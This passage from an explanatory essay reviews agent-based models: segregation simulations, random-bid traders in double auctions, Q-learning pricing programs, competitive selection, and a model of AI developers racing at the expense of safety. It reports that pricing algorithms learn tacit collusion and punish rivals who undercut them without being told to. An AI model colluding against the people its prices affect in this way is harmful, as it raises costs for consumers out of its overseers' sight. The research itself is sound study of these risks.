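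Bruch and Mare attributed their result to a "cascade toward integration". If a white resident moves by chance into a black neighbourhood, the linear rule makes the neighbourhood slightly more attractive to other white people and slightly less attractive to its black residents, so the next such move becomes more likely. Under the threshold rule, the move changes nobody's opinion of the neighbourhood, so the cascade does not start.

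Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, tried to reproduce the result and got a different one. Two programmers wrote the model separately in different languages, and their programs agreed. The city became integrated under the linear rule only when β was about 1, which makes choice very noisy. If half the vacancies are above a resident's threshold and half below, a resident with β = 1 moves to one below it 27% of the time. For comparison, functions that Bruch and Mare had fitted to survey data gave white respondents a weight of about 11.

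The measure of segregation in these runs was the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when every district has the same mix as the city and 1 when no district is mixed. Switching between Schelling's threshold rule and the linear rule changed the index by 0.11 at β = 1 and by 0.17 at β = 55. Raising β from 1 to 55 changed it by 0.25 under the threshold rule and by 0.53 under the linear rule. At β = 55, the linear rule led to more segregation than the threshold rule.

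Van de Rijt and colleagues also solved a version with two neighbourhoods, which shows why β matters so much. Let m be the share of whites who live in the first neighbourhood, and let the same share of blacks live in the second. One step of the linear rule turns m into

e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1 − m))).

Suppose the neighbourhoods start completely separate, so m is 100%. With β = 1, m falls to 73%, 61% and 56% in the first three steps and ends at 50%, as Bruch and Mare had described. With β = 3, it falls to 95%, then 94%, and stops at about 93%. An even mixture is the only equilibrium when β is below 2. When β is above 2, that mixture is unstable and the neighbourhoods stay largely separate.

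In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) admitted an error in their code, withdrew their findings for higher values of β, and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation. They did not accept that the shape of preferences is unimportant. In their corrected runs, weak preferences still produced more segregation under thresholds than under the linear rule. Strong preferences led to the same high level under both rules, but faster under the linear rule. They argued that van de Rijt and colleagues had found more segregation under the linear rule only because their runs stopped after a million steps. This is a fair criticism, and van de Rijt and colleagues had noticed the same effect in another of their own results. They in turn called the cascade at very low β a significant discovery.

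Part of the remaining difference arises because replacing the threshold rule with the linear rule at the same β changes the shape of residents' preferences and, in a fairly mixed city, also weakens them. For a resident with β = 1 choosing between a neighbourhood with 60% of their own group and one with 40%, the threshold rule gives values of 1 and 0, and the resident picks the first 73% of the time. The linear rule gives values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the figure falls to 55%. Bruch and Mare made a version of this point when they objected to treating shape and strength as separate causes.

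The two sides also disagreed about what chance represents in the model. Van de Rijt and colleagues argued that it cannot represent attractions the model leaves out, such as a nearby job or good schools. Such attractions last, so someone who moved for them would stay, whereas a resident in the model who has moved to an unwanted place is especially likely to move again. They compared low-β residents to people who choose homes by throwing darts at a map. In their reply, Bruch and Mare still counted omitted attractions as part of chance, and gave air quality and a nearby beach as examples. On this point, van de Rijt and colleagues seem right about the model as Bruch and Mare built it. Neither side ran a simulation to test whether a city of people with lasting reasons to live in different places would integrate.

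### Residents who want a mixture

Residents with a threshold do not mind segregation, so the segregation they produce is perhaps not very surprising. *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (Pancs and Vriend, 2003) replaces them with residents who like an even mixture best. At each step, a randomly chosen resident moves to the best available place anywhere. The table compares three kinds of resident on a board of 25 squares with ten residents of each type, on a board of 10,000 squares, and on a ring of 20 people. A cluster is a connected group of one type, so fewer clusters mean more segregation.

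| What residents want | Clusters, small board (random: 7.8) | Clusters, large board (random: just over 2,000) | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of their own type, otherwise indifferent | 2.1 | 3.6 | Two blocks in every run |
| An even mixture, and a majority of their own type rather than being outnumbered | 2.0 | 12 | Two blocks in every run |
| An even mixture, with either kind of majority equally unwelcome | 5.0 | About 1,700 | Two blocks in every run |

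On the boards, the result depends on what residents do when they cannot have their first choice. Residents in the second row all want to live in a mixed neighbourhood, but few such places are free at any time. When they cannot find one, they choose a neighbourhood of their own type over one in which they are outnumbered, and this preference is enough to separate the groups. In the third row, where residents lack this preference, the large board stays close to random. These differences remained when Pancs and Vriend joined the edges of the board, let everyone move at once, or let contented residents stay put.

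On the ring, even the residents without the asymmetry separate completely. The ring has no empty homes, so a mover squeezes in between two people. The evenly mixed places are at the border between two blocks, and each newcomer there pushes earlier arrivals back into their own block. Pancs and Vriend counted 18 arrangements of the 20 people in which everyone would have an even mixture, and none of their thousand runs ended in such an arrangement. The third kind of resident therefore segregates on the ring but stays mixed in another structure. The 2003 abstract says that a strict preference for integration "will" lead to segregation. The abstract of the 2007 journal version says "may", which fits the results on the boards better.

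Van de Rijt and colleagues found a similar result with diversity-seeking residents, who valued a neighbourhood made up entirely of their own group a quarter as much as an evenly mixed one, and a neighbourhood made up entirely of the other group at nothing. When preferences were strong, residents segregated if their satisfaction fell steadily on either side of an even mix, but stayed mixed if they were equally happy with anything from a quarter to three-quarters of their own group. Bruch and Mare objected that residents whose satisfaction falls steadily are fully satisfied only at exactly 50%, and a single arrival is enough to change that share.

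Bruch and Mare also tested a more realistic case, using survey answers from Detroit in 1992. White respondents preferred areas with more whites, while black respondents preferred mixed areas, and at least 85% of the black respondents were willing to live in neighbourhoods from 29% to 86% white. In the corrected simulation, segregation was very high if everyone had the white respondents' preferences and still high if each group had its own. If everyone had the black respondents' preferences, the index of dissimilarity was only about 0.1.

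This is close to the graded replacement that the substitution test requires. Changing the rule for only the black residents had little effect on the outcome, while changing the rule for everyone reversed it. One group's preference for separation was enough to keep the city divided.

Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, went further by making residents prefer to be in the minority. They scattered 498 residents of three types over a grid of 1,225 cells whose opposite edges connect. Residents are content if their own type makes up less than a third of the people within their radius of vision. Otherwise they walk up to ten cells in a random direction and settle in the first empty cell they reach.

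The city never settled when residents could see less than about 5 cells away. It also could not settle when everyone could see everyone, because nobody could then be in a minority. At radii in between, it settled, and in roughly three-quarters of the settled cities each type had formed clusters. These clusters grew with the radius to about 33 residents each, then shrank once residents could see almost the whole city.

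Muldoon and colleagues explain the clusters by what neighbours can see. Two residents who live side by side see nearly the same people, so a place that suits one suits others of the same type. With a radius of 8 cells, a resident sees about 80 people, and a cluster of 20 of its own type makes up only about a quarter of them. Residents who care only about the makeup of the wider community can therefore be satisfied living in small enclaves.

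The title slightly overstates the result. When Muldoon and colleagues measured mixing over the residents' full radius of vision, the types were more mixed than in a random city, as the residents wanted. The types were segregated into blocks only over shorter distances, about which these residents had no preference. Whether this counts as the same macro-outcome as Schelling's depends on the distance over which one measures it.

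### What agreement among the variants is evidence for

Studies like these are robustness analyses, a term that Muldoon and colleagues trace to a 1966 article by Richard Levins on models in population biology. The studies above do not support Muldoon and colleagues' description of Schelling's result as extremely robust, or their statement that every Schelling-like model they know of shows segregation. The large board of Pancs and Vriend stayed mixed when residents had no bias towards their own type, and the linear rule with β = 1 kept a city mixed even after the code was corrected. The later survey by Boke and colleagues contains ten variants that never segregate.

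Their more interesting argument is that robustness can make a model less informative. If a result appears only under narrow conditions, and those conditions match the world, the model has probably identified the mechanism. If the result appears under almost any conditions, several mechanisms could be at work, the equifinality that Schelling had pointed out. This argument helps correct the habit of treating robustness as confirmation. Michael Weisberg, one of the three, has also written separately on robustness analysis.

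Robustness helps someone predict the outcome without knowing what the residents think, which is the kind of knowledge Critch claimed for his competitive processes. Preventing the outcome still requires knowing the mechanism. In the model of Pancs and Vriend, making people less averse to being outnumbered would help, but the residents in Muldoon and colleagues' model already want to be outnumbered and form clusters anyway. Muldoon and colleagues suspect that most interventions would fail because another mechanism would take over. Their evidence cannot establish this, since they changed what residents want and see but not the rules under which people move. Schelling's cap on entry, in his tipping model, shows that such rules can matter.

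Agreement among variants also doesn't test the assumptions they all share. Nearly every model here places two groups on a grid or a ring. Group membership never changes, and residents care only about a neighbourhood's composition. Homes have no prices, and no landlord or bank refuses anyone. Fifty-four variants that all leave out prices are no better evidence about a city with prices than one variant would be. Residents who choose badly also stay in the city and try again, so any similarity in outcomes comes from residents responding alike. The AI risk writers rely on a different mechanism, in which competition removes those who differ.

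With those limits, segregation on the board is agent-agnostic for a fairly well-defined class of residents. A city with two groups of equal size, initially mixed at random, ends up segregated if its residents meet four conditions. They either prefer a neighborhood more as their own group's share of it rises, or demand a share of at least about 45%. They follow that preference much more often than chance (a β above about 3 in Bruch and Mare's model). They also look beyond the nearest vacancy and take any improvement they find. Within this class, it makes little difference whether preferences rise steadily or have a threshold, or whether residents search nearby or across the city.

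The class excludes many reasonable people, including residents who are content as a one-third minority in a large neighbourhood, those who mind being outnumbered no more than they mind uniformity, and those who hold out for an ideal home. Residents who like an even mixture but would rather be in a majority than a minority are harder to classify. They segregated the boards of Pancs and Vriend, where they placed no value on any minority position, but they would have kept the city mixed if they had been as broadly tolerant as the black respondents in Detroit.

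## Simulated markets that replace the traders

Schelling's residents chose among homes that had no prices. Simulated markets add prices, and their results can be compared more sharply with theory, because economists can often work out which trades and which price perfect competition would produce. The field that builds these markets is agent-based computational economics, which the economist Leigh Tesfatsion did much to establish. Its models compute what happens when individual buyers, sellers and firms deal with one another, without assuming that they reach an equilibrium. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, notes that the agents in most of these models learn from experience. The best-known study that replaced traders with simulated agents, however, used agents that could not learn.

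### Random bids in a double auction

In a continuous double auction, buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out offers at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid reaches an offer. Many stock exchanges use a version of it. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that when small groups of people trade this way, prices quickly approach the competitive equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers will supply. This happens even though each person knows only their own costs or values. Economists had usually attributed such results to the traders' skill in pursuing profit.

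Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested that explanation by replacing the traders. As Ladley describes the set-up, twelve traders bought and sold an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit and each seller a private cost, so a buyer who paid 70 for a unit worth 100 to them earned 30. The traders were business students in some sessions and programs in others. The programs called out whole numbers between 1 and 200, each with equal probability, regardless of what had happened before. Gode and Sunder called these programs zero-intelligence traders and wrote two kinds. The unconstrained kind could call any price. The constrained kind could not trade at a loss, so a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it and a seller never asked less than its cost.

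Their main measure was allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains as a percentage of the largest total possible. In markets with five different patterns of supply and demand, people and constrained programs both came close to 99%. Unconstrained programs reached at most about 90%, and their individual profits were further from the equilibrium predictions. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. This is very nearly an agent-agnostic claim, published almost three decades before Critch's post.

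### One small auction

Suppose three buyers value a unit at 100, 80 and 30, and three sellers can each supply a unit at a cost of 40, 50 and 90. At any price between 50 and 80, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. The two trades yield a total gain of (100 + 80) − (40 + 50) = 90. This total does not depend on which of the two buyers trades with which of the two sellers, or at what price, because the price only moves money from buyer to seller.

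Now let random traders take over in a simplified auction. At each step, a lottery picks one buyer and one seller from those who have not yet traded. Each calls a random price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the offer. Constrained buyers call anything from 0 to their value, and constrained sellers anything from their cost to 200. If a buyer's value v is above a seller's cost c, the chance that they trade when they meet is

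(v − c)² / (2v(200 − c)).

The chance that one random bid and one random ask let the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40 trade is about 11%. For the same buyer and the seller at 90, it is about 0.5%, because they can agree only on a price between 90 and 100, where random calls rarely land. Following every order in which the trades can happen gives these results.

| Who ends up trading | Total gain | Share of the maximum | Constrained traders | Unconstrained traders |
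|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers at 100 and 80, sellers at 40 and 50 | 90 | 100% | 96.9% of runs | Never |
| Buyers at 100 and 80, sellers at 40 and 90 | 50 | 56% | 2.0% of runs | Never |
| Buyers at 100 and 80, sellers at 50 and 90 | 40 | 44% | 1.1% of runs | Never |
| Everyone | 30 | 33% | Never | Every run |

Constrained traders, which are not allowed to trade at a loss, obtain 98.5% of the possible gain on average. Unconstrained traders call prices between 0 and 200 regardless of their values and costs, so a bid reaches an offer half the time and soon everyone has traded, including a buyer who gets only 30 from the unit and a seller who spends 90 to supply it. Constrained traders do well partly because the ban on losses keeps that buyer out, and partly because the most valuable trades have the widest range of acceptable prices and so tend to happen first.

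The gap depends on supply and demand. If the last buyer valued the unit at 85 instead of 30, everyone's trading would reduce the total gains very little, and unconstrained programs would look almost as good as constrained ones.

### Whose rule is the ban on losses?

Gode and Sunder treated the ban as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. If they are right, the ban is part of the structure, and almost anything else about the traders can vary. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the ban is part of the traders' own behaviour. An organiser has good reason to stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, the organiser would have to find out that value and make sure she brought no more money than that, which Gjerstad and Shachat remark would take interrogation, searches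 and confiscation. They conclude that the constrained programs refuse trades that would harm them, which economists call individual rationality. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly finds that these programs have more rationality built in than people had believed.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right about ordinary markets, where only the buyer knows what a purchase is worth to her, so the substitution test should treat the ban on losing trades as part of the trader's decision rule. Gode and Sunder's claim then covers only traders who refuse losing trades, and it fails for a wider class that includes their own unconstrained programs. The narrower class is still very large, ranging from random programs to business students. Gjerstad and Shachat also cite a proof for it, a 1975 theorem by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter about economies without externalities (effects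 on people outside a trade). If everyone in such an economy keeps making random proposals but never one that harms themselves, the economy reaches in finite time an allocation in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

A market could enforce something like the ban over time, because a trader who keeps overpaying eventually runs out of money. But this selection would work only after many losing trades. Gode and Sunder's programs follow the ban from their first bid, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether competition would produce traders who avoid losses.

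The class might also have gaps among intelligent traders. *Behavior of Trading Automata in a Computerized Double Auction Market*, by Rust, Miller and Palmer, reports on tournaments that began in 1990 at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Varied trading programs played the buyers and sellers, prices typically converged to the equilibrium, and efficiency was nearly 100%. But *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* concludes from simulations with smart traders that "Smart agents do not necessarily bring goodness to the market" and that restricting the traders' freedom raised efficiency. A clever trader might, for example, hold out for a better price and miss a trade that a random one would have made.

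Changing the market rules changes the result, as it must for passing the substitution test to mean anything. Ladley describes a later study in which Gode and Sunder kept random traders and varied the rules one at a time. With several rounds of bidding, traders missed fewer profitable trades. Collecting all bids and offers before matching them raised efficiency but made the market slower to find a price. In another study, efficiency fell when traders could take part in several linked markets at once.

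### Total gains and prices are different outcomes

Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, writes that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. Price is one of the sensitive outcomes. Gode and Sunder reported that prices converged towards the equilibrium in their constrained markets. Gjerstad and Shachat measured the spread of prices within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 with constrained random programs, compared with 1.70 in the later periods of sessions with people. A program that formed simple beliefs about which offers others would accept had a median of 1.74. With random programs, prices tend to narrow towards the end of a period, as the traders with the most extreme values and costs finish trading, but they scatter again when the next period starts and everyone has new units to trade.

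Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price can be wrong. The errors of random buyers and sellers cancelled out in Gode and Sunder's markets only because supply and demand were roughly mirror images.

Suppose the simplified auction has two buyers who value a unit at 100 and four sellers whose costs are all 50. Sellers competing for too few buyers should undercut one another until the price is 50. Constrained random sellers never ask less than 50, but competition doesn't push their asks down to that level. Every trade therefore takes place between 50 and 100, and the average price is 75 if the buyer and seller are equally likely to have called first and so set the price. Efficiency is still 100%, since both buyers are served and each trade creates a gain of 50. But the sellers receive half of the gains on average, whereas under competition they would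 receive none.

A test that measured only total gains would therefore miss what Christiano asked Critch about, which was who receives the proceeds.

Cliff and Bruten replaced the random programs with "zero-intelligence-plus" traders, each of which has a target profit margin and adjusts it a little whenever it observes a bid, an offer or a trade. Their prices were much closer to those of people, including in markets where random programs fail. Ladley points out that the learning makes such a match harder to interpret. When random programs match people, this suggests that the market rules produced the result, but when programs that learn match people, the cause could be the rules, the learning or both.

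Other strategies can also outperform random trading. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, used reinforcement learning to look for strategies that beat a market of simple traders, and found some. A population of such traders may therefore produce an efficient market but not last if traders can change their strategies.

### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

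Laboratory markets are small, and the experimenter chooses the values and costs. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) applied the approach to a real exchange in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*. A stock exchange keeps a list of waiting orders, called the order book. A patient trader adds an order to buy or sell at a stated price or better, while an impatient one trades immediately at the best price on the list. The spread, which is the gap between the lowest waiting offer to sell and the highest waiting bid to buy, is a cost of trading.

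In the model, both kinds of order arrive at random. Impatient orders arrive at rate μ, patient ones at rate α for each unit of price, and waiting orders disappear at rate δ. All orders have size σ. The predicted average spread is

(μ/α) × (0.28 + 1.86ε^(3/4)), where ε = σδ/μ.

Impatient orders widen the spread by using up the waiting orders closest to the middle, and patient orders narrow it by filling the gap. The model also predicts the rate of price diffusion, a measure of volatility that describes how fast uncertainty about the price grows with time.

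Farmer and colleagues measured the four rates and sizes for eleven stocks over 21 months, using about six million events, and compared the model's predictions with the actual spreads and volatility in the same period. The model explained 96% of the variance in the spread across the stocks and 76% of the variance in price diffusion. They had built the model before looking at the data, and then had to choose only the range of prices over which to count the patient orders. Eleven stocks is a small sample, so the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, but the fit is still striking for a model whose traders have no strategy.

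The model does not fully replace the traders, however, because it takes its order rates from the real market, and those rates reflect real people's decisions. Farmer and colleagues acknowledged this, explaining prices from order flow and leaving order flow itself for later. The results depend strongly on the rates. Doubling μ, which means making traders more impatient, multiplies the predicted price diffusion by about 5.7. So the structure of the auction largely determines the spread and volatility once the traders' patience is known, but the model does not explain that patience.

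The random model also wrongly predicts that price rises and falls reverse so regularly that a trader could profit from them. Mike and Farmer (2007), in *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility*, add that it fails to predict the absolute size of spreads and price movements, or how often very large movements occur. They replaced each random ingredient with a pattern found in the order data. For example, buy orders in real markets tend to follow buy orders, and the tendency is still detectable weeks later. They built the new model on one stock, AstraZeneca, and tested it on 24 further samples. It predicted the size and distribution of both spreads and price movements well for stocks with low volatility and small minimum price steps, but not for the others.

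### A stock market in which the speed of learning matters

The Santa Fe artificial stock market, which Brian Arthur, John Holland and colleagues described in a 1997 paper, has much more elaborate agents. Traders divide their money between a safe asset and a stock that pays an uncertain dividend. Each trader has a large set of forecasting rules. A rule might apply when the price is above its recent average, and predict the next period's price and dividend from the current ones. Traders act on the rules that have recently been most accurate. From time to time, a procedure modelled on natural selection replaces a trader's worst rules with new ones made by altering and combining the better rules.

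The outcome depended on how quickly the traders learned. When they revised their rules about once in a thousand periods, their forecasts settled close to the ones economic theory assigns to perfectly rational investors, and prices stayed near the level dividends justified. When they revised them about four times as often, rules based on past price patterns became established and survived, because enough traders used them to make them partly self-fulfilling. Trading was heavier in these runs, and the market had bubbles and crashes.

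Both cases have the same market rules, dividends and method of learning. The decision rules differ only in a few learning settings. Arthur, Holland and colleagues changed the time between revisions, how often new rules combined old ones, and how quickly traders updated their record of each rule's accuracy. These changes altered the character of the macro-outcome, so a claim about this market's volatility fails the substitution test over a class that contains both kinds of trader. A claim about the efficiency of a double auction still holds when random programs replace the students. The difference is that a buyer in Gode and Sunder's market knows what a unit is worth to her, whereas the value of a stock to a trader depends partly on what others will pay for it later, so each trader's best forecast depends on the other traders' forecasts.

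Ladley objects that the Santa Fe market has so many interacting parts, including evolution, learning and several kinds of rule, that it is hard to tell which of them causes a given result. This criticism applies less to the comparison between slow and fast learners than to the model's resemblance to real markets, because only the learning settings change in the comparison. But several of those settings changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

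### Pricing programs that learn to avoid competition

Firms increasingly let software set their prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two learning programs set prices for two rival firms to see whether the programs would compete. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each period, each program observed both firms' previous prices and then chose one of 15 prices. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 combinations of situation and price.

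A program has a table with one number for each combination, its current estimate of all the profit that will follow from choosing that price in that situation. After each period, it revises the one number it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. Calvano and colleagues used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 in their main experiment. With those values, if the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15. In each period, the program either charges the price with the highest estimate or picks a price at random to gather information. It always picks at random at first, about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and hardly ever after a million.

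Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn what they would under one-off competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopoly would. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% in all of them. In the main experiment, it was 85%.

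The programs might have set high prices only because they had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival kept following its learned strategy throughout, and the first program returned to its own after that period.

The rival cut its price in response, and then both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both firms had been charging 1.78 (each unit cost 1 to make), the rival dropped to about 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Economists call this punishment, because it removes the reward for undercutting. The forced cut lowered the first firm's long-run profits by 3% to 4% on average, and more than 95% of the cuts were unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both programs priced below it in the next period, which would not happen if prices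 were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

This forced deviation is also the recovery test that Critch's idea of robustness requires, and the programs pass. In 92% of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from all 225 possible situations. But the recovery depends on which programs are playing. When Calvano and colleagues paired each program with one that had learned from a different opponent, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

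The programs' profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Laboratory experiments with people had often found tacit cooperation between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four or more, though results in some recent experiments are closer to the programs'. Letting an extra firm enter and leave at random weakened cooperation the most. The gain fell below 60%, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. As theory predicts, the programs also priced almost competitively when they could not remember past prices or gave little weight to the future, because punishment is then either impossible or no deterrent.

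The direction of this result matters as much as its size for claims about competitive drift. Critch's Production Web assumes that firms under competition have to keep pace with the fastest. In Calvano and colleagues' market, each firm has an incentive to undercut the other, but agents that remember past prices and consider future profits learn not to. Frequent entry by other firms weakens this restraint but does not eliminate it. The competitive pressure in a market can therefore depend on who is competing in it.

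### How far the result depends on the algorithm

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which could mean years if a firm changed its prices every few minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, and firms might train their programs in simulation first, but the training does not carry over fully to a new rival. They also gave both firms the same kind of program, and noted that different kinds might coordinate less easily.

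*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared two ways of revising the table. In the first, as above, the program revises only its estimate for the price it charged. In the second, it also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's price and revises those estimates too. When programs gave no weight to future profits, the first method could lead to prices near the monopoly level, while the second led to competitive ones. A program using the first method may try a low price at a bad moment, lower its estimate for that price and not return to it for a long time. With the second, it can immediately calculate that undercutting would have earned more.

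High prices of this kind come from a failure to learn. They involve no punishment, since the programs do not care about the future. Calvano and colleagues had suspected the same of an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs without memory restricted output even more than programs with memory did. The short-sighted programs that Calvano and colleagues tested earned only modest extra profits, so the outcome depends on details of both the market and the algorithm. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined how the Q-learning programs work and concluded there was no immediate reason for alarm.

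Learning failure and punishment can produce the same high price, another case of equifinality, but they call for different remedies. A regulator could address learning failure by requiring firms to use better algorithms, but better algorithms might make the punishment problem worse. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both in one simulated financial market. They replaced the informed speculators of a standard theoretical model with reinforcement-learning programs, which earned above-competitive profits without any agreement. Under some conditions the programs held back because aggressive trading would set off retaliation. When other traders' random orders made prices noisy, the programs held back because a few unlucky losses had taught all of them to avoid aggressive strategies.

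These studies all assign algorithms to firms, but in practice firms choose their own and can replace one that loses money. Calvano and colleagues suggested studying that choice as a game. Olivier Compte does something close to this in *Learned Collusion* (revised 2025). He lets each firm's program have a built-in bias towards some actions, such as cooperative ones, and looks for biases that no firm would want to change given its rival's. The stable biases strongly favour collusion across many kinds of market, so letting firms select their own algorithms does not restore competition in his model. But the model includes only one family of programs, and a firm that could install a program from outside that family might find a way to profit from undercutting.

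## Simulated competition and races between AI developers

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs changed their behaviour as they learned. A market can also change without any learning, because successful firms grow and unsuccessful ones shrink. This is the simplest source of competitive drift, the sustained movement of a whole population towards some trait because competitors that have it gain on those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues rely on it in their argument about gradual disempowerment.

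### Selection without choice

The economist Armen Alchian described the mechanism in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms face too much uncertainty to know which action will earn the most, but those that happen to make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will continue, without knowing anything about the travellers. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can drive on, and the traffic pattern changes although nobody has chosen a new route.

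Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned such reasoning into simulations in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their simulated firms follow settled routines for producing and investing, and never calculate the best possible action. Profitable firms expand, while firms whose profits fall too low look for a better technique, either close to their present one or by copying others. In one simulation, output, wages and capital per worker rose in much the same way as in American data from 1909 to 1949, which Robert Solow had analysed with a theory in which firms maximise profits. An economist who saw only the simulated totals could have fitted Solow's kind of equation to them and wrongly concluded that the firms were maximising profits.

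The core of such models fits in one equation. Suppose a market contains fast firms, which skip safety checks, and careful firms, which pay for them. Let x be the fast firms' share of the market, and let the two types grow each period by the factors g_f and g_c. The fast firms' share in the next period is

x′ = x·g_f / (x·g_f + (1 − x)·g_c).

If fast firms have a share x of the market, and each period their business grows by a factor of g_f while careful firms' business grows by a factor of g_c, the ratio of fast to careful business, x/(1 − x), is multiplied by g_f/g_c each period. With growth factors of 1.05 for fast firms and 1.03 for careful ones, the ratio rises by about 1.9% a period. Fast firms with 1% of the market start at a ratio of 1 to 99, so the ratio must grow 99-fold for them to reach half the market. That takes ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03), or about 239 periods. Their share rises to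 6% after 100 periods, 32% after 200 and 76% after 300, although no firm changes its behaviour.

Now suppose that customers, insurers or a regulator reduce the fast firms' growth by three percentage points, to a factor of 1.02 per period. The ratio then falls by about 1% a period, and fast firms that held half the market drop back to 1% after about 471 periods. A penalty of two points keeps market shares constant, while a smaller one only slows the fast firms' gains in market share and a larger one reverses them.

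The drift goes in the same direction whether people or AI systems run the firms, and whether they skip the checks out of greed, laziness or a sincere belief that the checks are useless. The direction does depend on the payoffs, though, and here two points of growth are enough to reverse it. An agent-agnostic claim based on selection therefore holds only for a given set of payoffs.

The speed depends on the payoffs too. If a period is a year, the fast firms take more than two centuries to reach half the market. If they grow by a factor of 1.23 instead of 1.05, they take 26 years. Critch and Christiano disagreed about the size of this gap. The model also illustrates Christiano's side of the argument. By period 239 the careful firms have lost half the market but are about 1,170 times their original size. Their falling share hurts them only if they have to outbid the fast firms for something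 in fixed supply, such as the farmland and water in Critch's story.

When the gap is small, a weak opposing force can stop the drift. If 1% of the fast firms' business moves to careful firms each period, perhaps after a scandal or a strike, the fast firms' share levels off at 47.5%. Jedlička's complaint that the disempowerment scenarios leave out negative feedback therefore matters most where competition is mild.

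### Teams that race for one prize

Models of AI races usually replace steady growth with a single large prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early example. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

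Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with enmity and with the number of teams.

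Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
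| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous in every case compared when teams know more about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes as many precautions as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With a capability lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so closer races are more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker teams take more risks.

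Both patterns have exceptions. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 42% if everyone's capability is public and 56% if each team knows only its own. More teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

Enmity is a property of the teams, while their number and what they know are part of the model's structure. Halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing, and teams with no enmity take every precaution. The danger in this model is therefore not agent-agnostic if the agents considered include teams indifferent to who wins. Armstrong and colleagues solved for an equilibrium between perfect strategists and ran no simulation, though they suggested that real teams might reach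 it by repeatedly reducing their precautions in response to one another.

### When unsafe development spreads

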